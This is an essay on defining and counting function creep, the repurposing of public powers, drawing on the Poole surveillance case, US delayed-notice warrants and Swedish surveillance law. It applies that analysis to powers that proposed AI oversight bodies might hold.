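# Measuring function creep and choosing reference classes for how often public powers are repurposed

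## Power grants, repurposing and base rates

When a legislature gives a public body a power, it normally gives a reason too. Police may intercept calls to catch serious criminals, and a health agency may collect names to trace an infection. Later the body sometimes uses the power, or the data it has gathered, for something else. Scholars of law and privacy call this function creep when it happens gradually, and the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops has given the term an exact definition. Legislators are now proposing public bodies to oversee AI developers, and one worry is that the powers of these bodies will also end up serving other ends. How seriously to take that worry depends partly on how often other powers have been repurposed.

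From 10 February to 3 March 2008, an education officer working for Poole Borough Council, in southern England, secretly watched a family of five. Two callers had told the council that the parents were using a false address to get a child into an oversubscribed school. The officer visited the family's two properties every day, usually just driving past, and once followed the mother's car along ten roads to a school. The council had authorised this under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 (RIPA), which regulates covert surveillance by British public bodies. The grounds on its form were national security and the prevention or detection of crime or disorder. The council eventually decided that the family had lived in the catchment area, and the child got the place.

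The mother, Jenny Paton, complained to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which ruled in her favour in *Paton v Poole Borough Council* (2010). The tribunal found that the council had wanted to check an address and, if the address was false, to keep the child out of the school. The council had not shown that it was detecting crime. The tribunal also found the surveillance disproportionate and the authorisation invalid.

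### Purposes and baselines

A power grant is a law or order that gives a public body a specified power, such as watching people covertly, reading bank records, licensing a factory or freezing assets. RIPA is a slightly awkward example because, as the Home Office's 2009 consultation paper *Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000* pointed out, public bodies were already using most covert techniques before 2000, with almost no statutory control. The Act made them get an authorisation first. The council gained legal cover, since surveillance within a valid authorisation is lawful.

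Repurposing means using a granted power, or the data it yields, for a purpose other than the one chosen as the baseline. If a city puts cameras over a road to charge tolls, and the police then search the footage for a murder suspect, the police have repurposed the data.

The result then depends on the purpose baseline, the statement of original purpose with which one compares the later use. One can take it from the legal text, from what ministers told the public at the time, or from how officials used the power in its first years. For RIPA the choice makes a large difference. Parliament wrote six grounds for this kind of surveillance into the Act: national security, crime and disorder, economic well-being, public safety, public health, and tax collection. It also let a minister add new purposes by order, if both Houses approved. A further order in 2003 limited English and Welsh councils to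 crime and disorder. Poole is therefore repurposing when measured against the text, because the national security ground on its form was no longer available to the council and the tribunal found that the crime ground did not fit the facts.

Newspapers and trade journals often used a different baseline. In a Solicitors Journal report, *Council slammed over use of surveillance powers*, Gilg wrote of "anti-terror surveillance powers". By that baseline, nearly everything a council does under RIPA is repurposing. That would include a case the Home Office held up as a good one, in which a council's trading standards unit used surveillance and phone records against three roofers who had talked eleven elderly people into paying more than £150,000 for unnecessary work. The Home Office flatly denied that RIPA was anti-terrorism legislation, and the Act's wording in 2000 supports this. But the department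 was defending its own law nine years later, and ministers' speeches from 2000 would be better evidence of how they had promoted it.

Repurposing can be lawful, openly debated and plainly beneficial. The roofers went to prison for between three and six years, and few people would call that an abuse of power. If Parliament had held a debate and added "checking entitlement to school places" to the list of purposes, Poole's surveillance could have been lawful, but it would still have been repurposing against the list of 2000. People also disagree about the merits of the actual case. The Independent Surveillance Review, a later British inquiry, recorded that some people think it perfectly reasonable for a council to check who qualifies for a school place, while others would reserve such intrusive surveillance for national security.

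Even officials disagreed about where proper use of RIPA ended. The Home Secretary, Jacqui Smith, wrote in 2009 that councils should not use it to investigate dog-fouling. But the Chief Surveillance Commissioner, who inspected the use of these powers, wrote in the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* for 2008-2009 that the law lies in Acts and court decisions, "not in ministerial statements". If the government did not want councils to use a power, he wrote, Parliament should remove it.

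A power can also be abused without being repurposed. An investigator who spends months filming a benefit claimant's children to prove a real fraud has used the power for its intended purpose, but may well have abused it. A count of repurposings will therefore miss some abuses, and it will include some uses that most people would welcome.

### Units, denominators and rates

Poole can be counted as one case of repurposing or as several. It involved one law, one council, one new purpose, one authorisation form and five people, and the Independent Surveillance Review counted six occasions on which the council used surveillance. Each of these counts is defensible, so anyone measuring repurposing has to fix a unit of count, that is, decide whether one case is a grant, an authority, a purpose or a single use. If the unit is the law, RIPA is one case however many councils misused it. Counting single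 uses may produce thousands of cases from one law, and they will hardly be independent of each other.

The denominator is every unit that could have been repurposed, whether or not it was. If the unit is a single authorisation, an actual denominator is available for the Poole case. According to the Office of Surveillance Commissioners' *Annual Report of the Chief Surveillance Commissioner* for 2007-2008, public authorities outside law enforcement granted 9,535 authorisations for "directed surveillance" that year. Directed surveillance is the legal term for what Poole did, which was to covertly watch particular people for a specific investigation.

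Dividing one by 9,535 doesn't show that the problem was negligible, because no tribunal examined the other 9,534 authorisations. The commissioners' inspectors saw only a sample of them. In 2008-2009 the inspectors were still finding councils that had approved surveillance on grounds that councils had been unable to use since 2003, but the Office of Surveillance Commissioners reported only "some instances", with no figure. The denominator is also too broad for a question about councils. Government departments granted more than half of the 9,894 authorisations in 2008-2009. There is therefore a decent count of how often public bodies used the power, but no comparable count of how often they used it for the wrong purpose.

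A base rate is the share of a defined set of cases in which an event occurred within a stated period. If forty cities installed toll cameras, and within ten years police in ten of those cities were using the footage for investigations unrelated to tolls, the ten-year base rate of repurposing is 25 percent. The figure must include the period because a power granted in 1950 has had far longer to be repurposed than one granted last spring.

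A reference class is the set of past cases used to estimate the base rate for a new case. If forty cities already have toll cameras, they are the obvious reference class for the next city to install them. The choice is harder for a kind of public body with almost no precedents, where candidate classes might include surveillance laws, financial regulators and safety inspectorates. There is no formula for choosing among them, and they may have quite different rates of repurposing.

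### Why a list of examples is not enough

A warning that governments will use an AI regulator for other purposes is a slippery slope argument. Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, defined a slippery slope broadly, as any situation in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the probability that others will take decision B, which that person opposes. In one of his examples, gun registration might lead to confiscation by making it easier, because the police would know which houses to search. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, an overview in Philosophy Compass, likewise treats the common form of the argument as a prediction. To assess it, one asks how likely the bad outcome is and whether it is as bad as the speaker thinks.

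Both works treat the argument as a claim about probability. A list of bad examples shows that the probability is above zero, which hardly anyone disputed, but not whether it is closer to 1 percent or 80 percent.

Suppose a campaigner against a new AI regulator in a made-up country has five solid cases in which an agency used a power for something new within ten years of getting it. The campaigner's pamphlet could be identical whether the country had made six grants of that kind or five hundred. If it made six, the rate is 83 percent, and anyone drafting the seventh should expect it to be repurposed too and write the limits accordingly. If it made five hundred, the rate is 1 percent, and the campaigner has found the rare exceptions.

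The 1 percent figure holds only if somebody checked all five hundred grants. If researchers looked properly at fifty and found all five cases there, the rate among the grants they examined is 10 percent, and the other 450 are unknown. This is a serious problem with covert powers, because their targets may not find out. Jenny Paton learned of the surveillance because council staff told her at a meeting two weeks after it ended. But a council spying on a family makes a very good newspaper story, so the cases that do surface get a lot of attention. Nobody can tell from the coverage alone whether secrecy or publicity has the larger effect.

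Intuition is also a poor substitute for counting. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford (2011), in *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument*, tested how people move from one judgement to the next. *Slippery Slope Arguments* describes work by the same team in which participants decided whether a region deserved protected status as an area of natural beauty, based on its number of animal species. Many who had said no changed their minds when they heard that a similar region had been given the status. Participants also found slippery slope arguments more convincing when the start and end of the slope seemed similar. This is decent evidence that one precedent can shift where people draw a category's boundary. But species counts are very different from statutes, and the overview warns that a slide can seem more or less likely than it is.

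Overestimating the risk can also do harm. Volokh describes a "slippery slope inefficiency", in which a useful measure fails because enough people reasonably fear what might follow it. He wrote that his analysis "cries out for empirical research", but that such research is hard because one often cannot tell whether one decision caused a later one or whether the later one would have happened anyway.

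A base rate measures how often new uses followed a grant, not how many of them the grant caused. The two could differ widely in Poole's case. Without RIPA, the same officer might have followed the same car without filling in a form, and Paton would have had no specialist tribunal to complain to.

### Powers an AI oversight body might hold

An AI oversight body is a public body with powers over AI developers or users. It could hold any mix of five powers. Each power has a plausible first purpose, and a second is easy to imagine.

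| Power | What it lets the body do | An imaginable later use |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Make developers report accidents, security breaches and dangerous behaviour by their models | Evidence in unrelated consumer or employment cases |
| Access to models for testing | Examine a model, perhaps before release, for dangerous capabilities | Grading the political slant of its answers |
| Records of computing power and customers | See who is buying or renting large amounts of computing power | Tax or immigration enforcement |
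| Licensing | Require permission to train or release certain models | Favouring domestic firms |
| Orders to halt | Stop the training or use of a model | Leverage over a company in a contract dispute |

American legislators proposed versions of several of these in 2026. A 269-page bipartisan bill from June would require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* that a House bill proposed a power to shut down or restrict risky models in July, after a hacking incident involving OpenAI. The Department of Homeland Security could issue the order only in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).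 A Senate draft described by Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* pairs a power to block unsafe models with a duty of care for AI firms, and its headline terms don't limit that power to emergencies.

The widest grant is in the Ban Superintelligence Act, which Wilkins (2026) covered in November in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, and its secretary would get complete access to the laboratories' digital and physical infrastructure. The secretary would also define "advanced", using a threshold that can change as the technology does. A secretary who lowered that threshold until it covered a university's small research model would be acting within the wording of the law. This would not be repurposing when measured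 against the text, but it quite possibly would be when measured against the aim in the bill's title.

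## What function creep means

Hundreds of publications a year use the term "function creep", usually to criticise a new use of a database or technology. Koops (2021) says nobody had written a paper about the concept itself, and wrote *The concept of function creep* to fill that gap. Most authors had briefly described it as the gradual expansion of a system beyond its original purpose, and assumed that readers already understood the term.

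That short description also fits telephones, which have gradually expanded far beyond making calls, yet people mostly call that innovation. To explain why some expansions get the insulting name instead, Koops defined function creep as a change in "a data-processing system's proper activity" that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". Each part of this definition rules out some kinds of change.

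### The definition, part by part

*Change*, the simplest part of the definition, means that the system must differ from what it was before. A system that officials designed for many purposes from the start does not count, however much people dislike it. Without this condition, a complaint about creep would be no different from a complaint about bad design. Driving licences are a clear case of change because governments introduced them for road safety and they gradually became an accepted proof of identity, as *Public health research using cell phone derived mobility data in sub-Saharan Africa* notes.

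American welfare offices are a less clear case. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep covers only outward expansion, so the concept would miss a system that keeps its overall role but shifts its emphasis, for instance from supporting claimants towards controlling them. This is a fair criticism of the short description, but a weaker one of Koops's definition, which uses the word "change" where others use "expansion". Under that definition, a welfare system that slowly went from helping people to checking up on them could well qualify.

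The thing that changes must be a *data-processing system*, such as a fingerprint database or a contact-tracing app. EURODAC, the EU's database of asylum seekers' personal and biometric details, clearly qualifies. Privacy International's *The EURODAC debate* described the dispute over new uses of it as one about authorities breaking promises they had made when they collected the information. The restriction to data-processing systems makes sense because data is unusually easy to reuse. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, quoted in Carrigan's *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015), argued that the step from target marketing to tracking terrorists is tiny for a statistician, since the same tools do both. The restriction excludes hammers and the power to close a factory. Poole council's surveillance is borderline because the officer gathered information about a family,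 but it is odd to call an officer following a car a data-processing system.

The system's *proper activity* is what it is supposed to do, not everything people can do with it. A teaching page on digital ethics, *function creep*, illustrates this with a hammer, which is for hitting nails even though a murderer could use one. Likewise, a police clerk who looks up an ex-partner in a database misuses it without changing what it is for. If the police start selling lookups to landlords as a regular service, the database's proper activity has clearly changed. Cases like the toll cameras, whose footage the police search for a murder suspect, fall in between. A hundred searches a week would probably change the cameras' proper activity and one probably wouldn't, but the definition sets no threshold.

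*Imperceptibly transformative* is the trickiest part. "Transformative" means a change in kind, so a database that only gets bigger or faster doesn't count. "Imperceptibly", taken literally, would mean that nobody could ever spot a case. Koops is clearer in a 2020 version of the paper, *The Concept of Function Creep*, writing that function creep differs from innovation because people insufficiently acknowledge the change as transformative and so as something they need to discuss. They may notice every step without realizing that the steps add up to a different system.

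Forensic DNA databases are a good example. Dahl and Sætnan's 2009 article about them has the words "It all happened so slowly" in its title. According to the digital ethics page, authorities in Britain and Norway widened the purposes of these databases in the name of security. The expansion put pressure on the presumption of innocence and revealed to some citizens relatives they hadn't known about.

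It is harder to say whether function creep can happen within a single purpose. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* describes an American system that checks health records for side effects. When researchers see a possible side effect, they want to break the data down by age, ethnicity or existing illness. These questions are all about vaccine safety, but the article warns that enough of them could turn a monitoring system into a general research tool. Whether that is a change in kind depends on how broadly one describes the original activity.

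Finally, the change must be *therewith contestable*, meaning that people have grounds to dispute it because it is transformative and has gone unacknowledged. It needn't be illegal or harmful. Koops needs this condition to explain why the term is a criticism, without assuming that the critics are right. The grounds for objecting are clear when police quietly start using infection-tracing data, but less clear when epidemiologists study phone records that companies keep for business reasons. The article on mobility data in Africa calls this function creep too, but adds that ethical worries usually arise when the new function is less benign than the old one.

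### Older ideas behind the definition

Koops assembled the definition from several older ideas, and the toll cameras can illustrate most of them. Reverse adaptation, a term from Langdon Winner's 1977 book *Autonomous Technology*, means that people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. The city owns cameras, so officials start looking for problems that cameras can solve. Self-augmentation means that technology adds to its own growth, because each advance makes others possible. Once software can read number plates, it is fairly easy to map everybody's journeys.

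Other ideas come from the study of policy. Incrementalism is making policy by small adjustments to what already exists. Policy spillover occurs when action in one area creates pressure for action in another, as when toll enforcement turns up thousands of uninsured drivers. A ratchet effect makes a step easier to take than to reverse. For example, a city installs extra cameras for a summit and still has them years later.

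Transformative use comes from American copyright law, where courts ask whether someone who borrowed from a work gave it a new purpose or character or merely copied it. Similarly, the same footage can become something different when someone else uses it. Koops also draws on the slippery slope argument. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, by Rizzo and Whitman, distinguishes such arguments from slippery slope events, which are the slides themselves. People who warn of a slippery slope are predicting an event, while people who complain of function creep usually claim that at least part of it has already happened.

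### A move in a debate

Koops also claims that people who use the term are making two points at once. Suppose a health ministry lets the police search its infection-tracing database for missing children, then for violent offenders, and then for people with unpaid fines. Ministers present each addition as one more item on a list. An opponent who calls this function creep is saying that the change only looks linear, and that a health tool has turned into a police tool. The opponent is also saying that the ministry owes the public a justification for this change, which it hasn't given because it has only ever justified the latest item.

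The ministry can reply using Koops's remedy, which is for the people responsible for a system to assess regularly what it is doing and discuss the effects of possible creep. If creep has occurred, Koops says they should argue that the change fits what the system is supposed to do and, where necessary, make the change more acceptable. They might win that argument, but the word "creep" makes it harder because, as Koops notes, its connotations include slowness, invisibility, stealth and uncanniness.

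### Rival definitions and mission creep

Earlier definitions were looser. Winner's reverse adaptation describes a cause of function creep more than it defines the term, and the digital ethics page cites Dahl and Sætnan mainly for its unintended consequences. For Andrejevic, function creep is the reuse of data for new and perhaps unforeseen purposes, whether or not anyone hides or disputes it. *Privacy by Design* (2015), a book chapter about automated border control, defines it in legal terms as a breach of the purpose specification principle, the data-protection rule that whoever collects personal data must say what it is for.

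These differences affect which cases count. Suppose a parliament holds a long public debate and then votes to let the police search an asylum database. This is function creep by Andrejevic's definition. It probably isn't a breach of purpose specification, provided the new law names the new purpose. It probably isn't function creep by Koops's definition, because everybody acknowledged what was changing. It is certainly repurposing when measured against the original law.

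"Mission creep" is the other common term, and authors disagree on how it relates to function creep. *Short- and Long-Term Predicted and Witnessed Consequences of Digital Surveillance*, a review of research on COVID-19 surveillance, uses "function creep" for changes to a data-processing system and "mission creep" for the expansion of a project or intervention beyond its original aim, particularly when it outlives the crisis it was meant for. *The ethics and value of contact tracing apps* reports that people use the terms as synonyms, but also use "function creep" for the stealthy addition of features to an app.

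The term "mission creep" fits legal powers more naturally, but using it still requires choosing a baseline. The University of Bristol's *Technology and "Mission Creep"* applies the term to RIPA, the British surveillance law behind the Poole case, and describes the Act as a measure against serious crime and terrorism. That baseline is close to the newspapers' and much narrower than the Act's text.

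### Is repurposing simply normal?

The sharpest objection to the concept is that it treats normal repurposing as an exception. In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that designers build face recognition and similar systems to be adaptable, so people should expect new uses, including harmful ones. A model that recognises tents in satellite images can estimate a refugee camp's population, and could presumably also help an army find the camp. Kornweitz calls function creep the "modus operandi" of any algorithmic system. On this view, calling it an aberration lets people pretend they control what their systems do.

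The essay's main case involves the UN World Food Programme, which keeps biometric data on aid recipients in a database called SCOPE. The programme announced a partnership with Palantir, an American data and defence firm, to streamline its logistics. Red Crescent workers in Syria then feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and punish them. According to the World Food Programme, Palantir had no access to SCOPE. The database's function hadn't changed, so Koops's definition doesn't apply, but the workers had good reason to be afraid.

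Kornweitz also argues that dominant groups usually decide what a system is properly for, and that departing from their purpose can be good. In one of the essay's examples, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that gave patients health risk scores. It used past health costs as a stand-in for medical need. Because hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients, it rated them healthier than equally sick white patients. Race wasn't among its variables, so the researchers had to infer it. Kornweitz regards their study as a useful repurposing of the system.

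The claim that function creep is normal has a decent answer. Koops's definition doesn't require function creep to be rare, and a common practice may still need justifying. A base rate also measures what people did with a system, not everything its adaptability allowed. Two cities can buy identical cameras, yet only one might give its footage to the police. Kornweitz generalizes from a few cases to all algorithmic systems without a denominator, as the campaigner's pamphlet does. If merely possible uses counted, as the Syrian case might suggest, every system would be a case of function creep from its first day. The rate would always be 100 percent and couldn't distinguish a risky power from a safe one.

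Who sets the baseline is a much harder question. The best anyone can do is probably to choose a baseline openly and show how the result changes under another.

A version of the normality claim has also been made without reference to algorithms. De Vries (2011) argues in *Hoe waarschijnlijk is function creep?* ("How likely is function creep?") that function creep is a structural part of policy development, and that policy instruments tend to end up serving purposes nobody intended when officials developed them. That claim doesn't give a rate, but if it is right, repurposing should turn up often in counts of quite different powers, and not only where governments hold databases.

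### Counting changes or counting objections

Koops's definition wasn't designed for counting cases, and "contestable" is the hardest term in it to measure. A change can be contestable without anyone contesting it, but researchers can't observe contestability directly. In practice they will look for complaints, court cases and angry newspaper articles, so their count will depend on who objects.

Suppose two countries each open ten health databases to the police. In the first, a combative press and three privacy charities attack eight of the changes, while in the second a single lawyer attacks one. A researcher who counted only disputed changes as function creep would find eight cases in the first country and one in the second, even though both governments did the same thing. The country with better watchdogs would therefore look like the more dangerous place to grant a power.

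Objections to function creep can also outnumber actual cases. *An investigation of media reports of digital surveillance* found 264 reports from the first year of the pandemic observing that digital surveillance could lead to function creep. Journalists questioned, for example, why Moscow planned to keep tracking data from its quarantine app for a year. These reports mostly expressed worries about what might happen next, and several could easily concern the same app, so they can't be converted into a count of repurposed systems. The review of COVID-19 surveillance research found the same pattern among scholars. Thirty of the works it covered raised some form of creep, but the discussion was largely speculative and relied on what governments had done after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

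Researchers should record a change of purpose separately from any objections to it. They first check whether the later use falls outside the baseline, and only then whether anyone complained. The count would include driving licences even if nobody had ever minded showing one at a bank.

### Extending the definition to legal powers

The other difficulty is that Koops's definition covers only data-processing systems. Of the powers an AI oversight body might hold, it covers incident reports, records of computing customers and stored results from testing models, but not licensing or orders to halt. A regulator that refuses a licence in order to protect a domestic firm may not have processed any data in a new way.

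Scholars already describe legal powers as creeping, so applying the term "function creep" to them wouldn't be odd. Garben (2019), in *Competence Creep Revisited*, asks why the EU's powers keep spreading into core areas of state power despite treaty reforms meant to contain them. *Creep and normalisation* (2014) concerns extraordinary criminal-justice powers that expand into areas nobody intended. The legal scholar Dov Fox (2014) wrote about "interest creep", in which vague aims like "national security" stretch to cover separate government concerns. He was writing about how judges review laws, but the stated aim of "safety" in a licensing statute could stretch in much the same way.

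Markus Naarttijärvi's *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) is the most direct precedent, because it applies the term "function creep" to surveillance mandates themselves. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone-tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but couldn't, usually no more than three people a year. In the late 1980s a parliamentary committee considered widening the law and called further exceptions "out of the question". In 2007 a new act gave the security service a wider mandate for preventive surveillance, and the government cited the old deportation rules to argue that this was not unprecedented. The case closely matches what Koops describes, a change in kind that its defenders present as one more step, except that what changed was a law.

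Function creep can therefore be extended to legal powers with a fairly small change, by replacing a data-processing system's proper activity with the purposes for which a public body is supposed to use a power. Function creep in a legal power is then an imperceptibly transformative, and therewith contestable, change in those purposes. A count has to drop "imperceptibly" and "contestable", since both depend on who was paying attention. It should instead cover repurposing, which is any use of the power outside its purpose baseline, including a single use. One halt order issued to win a contract dispute isn't creep, because nothing gradual has happened, but it belongs in the count and could still cost a company a fortune.

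The extension does make the evidence harder to find. When police gain access to a health database, somebody has to set up accounts or copy files, which leaves traces an auditor can look for. A halt order that prevents a disaster and one that punishes an awkward supplier may have identical wording. The company knows it has received an order, but an investigator still has to establish the reason for it. In the Poole case, it took a tribunal to establish the reason.

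## Rules for deciding what to count as repurposing

Rules for counting repurposings should let two coders work separately from the same documents and reach mostly the same results. A coder reads the evidence on a case and records it under fixed headings. The coders have to settle the baseline first, because they can't call a use new until they know what the old one was.

### Choosing the baseline

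American delayed-notice search warrants are a good test case because the courts publish yearly figures and whether the power counts as repurposed depends almost entirely on the baseline. Federal agents who search a house normally have to leave a copy of the warrant. A delayed-notice warrant lets them search in secret and tell the occupant weeks or months later, which is why critics call it "sneak and peek". Congress expressly authorised these warrants in section 213 of the USA Patriot Act, passed in October 2001, weeks after the 11 September attacks.

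The Justice Department told Congress that the Act would help investigators stop terrorists before they struck. By that justification, a delayed-notice warrant counts as repurposing if it is used for anything other than terrorism. Witmer-Rich (2014), in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches*, counted 5,601 warrants in fiscal year 2012, of which 34 were for terrorism investigations and 4,321 for drug investigations. The repurposing rate is therefore 99.4 percent. Common Dreams (2014) reported a similar share for 2013 and quoted Mark Jaycox of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, who complained that a power intended for exceptional circumstances had become "an everyday investigative tool".

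The text of section 213, however, covers any federal crime, so the repurposing rate measured against the text is zero, however many drug warrants the courts issue. Jerrold Nadler, a congressman whose district included the World Trade Center site, objected to this breadth during the debate, asking "What does that have to do with terrorism?" The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report 2023* recorded 16,987 requests for warrants, of which judges denied 73. Drug offences accounted for 72 percent of warrants, fraud for 6 percent and weapons offences for 5 percent. If the baseline is terrorism investigations, at least 83 percent of the warrants are therefore repurposing. The office's *Delayed Notice Search Warrant* tables now run to September 2024 and also sort requests by offence, but they don't show which baseline is right.

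Under a third baseline, early practice, drug searches are the original use and terrorism searches are the later one. Witmer-Rich traced the first reported case to 1985, and a Drug Enforcement Administration agent had requested that warrant. In 2000, Congress dropped a delayed-notice provision that had come from methamphetamine legislation. Even the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) acknowledged that the searches were older than the Act, though it said that their use outside terrorism investigations confirmed its "worst fears".

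Officials repeatedly told Congress that section 213 would help fight terrorism, but also that it would merely create a uniform standard for an existing practice. A coder who counts only the first statement as the public justification gets a repurposing rate near 100 percent, while one who accepts both could reasonably get a rate near zero.

The statute's text should be the main baseline because both coders can read the same words, whereas with speeches they first have to agree on which ones matter. But a power that the law allows for any purpose can never count as repurposed under this baseline, so the vaguest laws would show the least repurposing. Coders should therefore also record the purposes that the government gave the legislature before the vote, and publish both results. They shouldn't average the two, because the midpoint between 0 and 99.4 percent doesn't measure repurposing against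 either baseline. The way a power was first used is a useful baseline mainly where the power is older than its statute.

### Which changes to record

Only a new purpose counts as repurposing, but a power can also change in other ways. If police use a city's toll cameras to search for a murder suspect, that is a new purpose. The purpose stays the same if the city gives a neighbouring city's toll office access (a new user), starts charging cyclists (a new target group), has the cameras identify faces (deeper intrusion) or stops deleting footage once it is a month old (a weaker safeguard). Coders should record all five kinds of change, because counting only new purposes can make a power look much more stable than it is.

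In his history of Swedish surveillance in Verfassungsblog, Markus Naarttijärvi describes surveillance as developing along three axes: depth (how detailed a picture it gives of a person), scope (the range of people, groups or phenomena it can cover) and safeguards against abuse. New purposes, users and target groups belong roughly under scope.

The history begins with preventive surveillance, which doesn't require the police to suspect anyone of a particular crime. The baseline is the 1973 act on tapping the phones of suspected terrorists whom Sweden couldn't deport. The 2007 act extended preventive surveillance to other people and certain other national security crimes. It also set a stricter test for individuals. Belonging to an organisation was no longer enough, and there had to be "particular reasons to assume" that the specific person would commit a serious crime.

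The 2012 act gave law enforcement agencies access to past communications metadata, records of who contacted whom and where their devices were, but not what they said. The agencies could use it against any crime that might bring two years in prison, without needing a specific level of suspicion, and could authorise their own requests. In 2015 Sweden loosened the 2007 test because evidence of future crimes had proved hard to find. The new test required only a "significant risk", and less for people connected to a dangerous organisation. In 2019, after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, prosecutors took over approving metadata requests.

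Signals intelligence needs a separate baseline. In 2008 Sweden let its defence radio agency, the FRA, collect communications from fibre-optic cables crossing the border. After a public backlash, the government promised a clear boundary between military intelligence and law enforcement. The police and the Security Service could receive relevant reports but couldn't direct the collection. In 2013 the Security Service and a national police department were allowed to direct it, although the police couldn't receive intelligence on matters already under criminal investigation. In 2019 Sweden replaced that limit with a ban on the police and the Security Service using the intelligence in criminal investigations.

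| Step | New purpose | New user | New target group | Deeper intrusion | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preventive surveillance (baseline 1973)** | | | | | |
| 2007: wider mandate | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Stricter individual test |
| 2012: past metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker |
| 2015: lower threshold | No | No | No | No | Weaker |
| 2019: prosecutors approve requests | No | No | No | No | Stronger |
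| **Signals intelligence (baseline 2008)** | | | | | |
| 2013: police direct collection | No | Yes | Unclear | No | New limit on reports |
| 2019: limit on reports removed | No | No | No | No | Weaker |

Counting new purposes gives two steps, in 2007 and 2012. This leaves out the 2015 change and the signals intelligence reform of 2019, even though both weakened a limit that the government had earlier offered as reassurance. Naarttijärvi calls such changes safeguard rollbacks and warns that they are often too technical to attract much public interest. A count based on newspaper reports would probably miss them too.

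Rolling back a safeguard can be sensible. Under the old limit, for example, the FRA would have had to stop reporting on a planned terrorist attack once the police opened an investigation into it. Coders should record that the safeguard got weaker, without judging whether the change was justified.

The coding for 2013 is debatable. The 2008 rules already let police receive reports relevant to their work, so by that standard they gained control but not a new purpose. Someone who started from the government's assurance that the system was aimed at foreign threats might well code the change as a new purpose.

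Changes to safeguards also need to be judged against a baseline. Section 213 originally required agents to give notice of a secret search within a "reasonable period", and two American appeals courts had previously treated seven days as the normal limit. In 2005 Congress set the limit at 30 days, with extensions. That limit is stricter than the original wording but looser than the courts' rule.

Depth is the hardest axis to code because it can change without any new law. In the 1960s, Swedish metadata surveillance recorded the numbers someone called from a landline. It can now track a phone's location minute by minute, yet Naarttijärvi found that legislators kept reusing the old privacy analysis almost word for word. Coders who look only at statutes will miss these changes, so they should also check every few years what each power can reveal.

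Congress wanted to know how often agents secretly entered homes and businesses, but Witmer-Rich warns that the American warrant totals probably also include phone tracking, GPS tracking and e-mail searches. The increase from about 174 warrants in 2006 to 5,601 in 2012 therefore doesn't prove that secret entries became 32 times as common.

### Size, approval and reversal

Coders also need a rule for how different a later use must be to count as repurposing. If de Vries is right that policy instruments tend to end up serving purposes nobody intended, a very low threshold would count almost every instrument as repurposed. Coders can write down the problem that the baseline addresses, as far as possible in the law's own words, and check whether the later use addresses the same problem. Putting toll cameras on a second bridge still addresses unpaid tolls, but using them to look for a murderer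 doesn't. A single search of that kind is enough to count as repurposing. Coders separately record whether the new use was single, repeated or routine.

A change of purpose should count even if parliament approved it. From July 2024, for example, Swedish authorities could use secret data interception to find people hiding from arrest, detention or a sentence, according to *It will be easier to enforce decisions involving deprivation of liberty* from the Riksdag, Sweden's parliament. Parliament voted for this openly, but it was still a new purpose for a tool previously used to prevent, investigate and prosecute serious crime. Every step in the Swedish table went through formal lawmaking, so excluding approved changes would leave nothing in it to count. Someone worried mainly about officials secretly exceeding their powers needs a different figure, so coders should record whether each change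 came from a statute, a ministerial order, a court ruling or practice alone.

Coders need a rule for when a new statute resets the baseline. If every statute does, no statute can repurpose an older power, and if none does, every later surveillance law in Sweden is measured against the 1973 act. A reasonable compromise is to keep the old baseline if the new law amends the older power, or if the government defends the new law by pointing to the older one. The 2007 act clearly qualifies because the government cited the deportation rules as a precedent. The case for the 2012 act is weaker because it rests on Naarttijärvi's general observation that each reform referred back to an earlier one. Coders should include it but mark it as doubtful.

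A reversal should have its own date and shouldn't erase the original entry. If police search toll footage for six years and a court then stops them, the record at year ten should show both that the cameras were repurposed and that the repurposing ended. Anyone deciding whether to grant a similar power would want both facts. A reversal can be partial. When Swedish prosecutors took over metadata requests, the police lost the right to approve their own requests but kept access to the data.

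The record should also include refused proposals, because they are occasions when a power could have grown and didn't. Swedish committees, for example, declined to widen preventive surveillance in 1988 and 1989. A history that began in 2007 would omit both refusals and make expansion look more automatic than it was.

### Recording severity

A yes-or-no count gives the same weight to a council checking an address and an agency secretly searching a home. The German surveillance barometer, a project of the Max Planck Institute for the Study of Crime, Security and Law, aims to score such differences by combining which powers the law grants, how often officials use them and how intrusive each use is.

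Kilchling and Ellebrecht describe six steps in *How to Design a Surveillance Barometer*. Researchers first identify areas of life that produce sensitive data, such as the home, communications and finances. They list the legal powers that reach into these areas and score how intrusive each power is. Then they collect figures on actual use and multiply intrusiveness by frequency. Finally, they combine the scores into indices for a state, an agency sector or a type of surveillance. Intrusiveness and frequency each run from 1 to 10, so the product runs from 1 to 100. The frequency scale is logarithmic because some powers are used a handful of times a year and others millions of times.

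The intrusiveness score starts with nine factors that make a power more severe, including how private the information is, how long the surveillance can last and how secret it is. Nine more cover limits and safeguards, such as the need for authorisation and the duty to delete data. If S is the severity score and M the score for limits and safeguards, the final score is

S − S × 0.15 × M/10.

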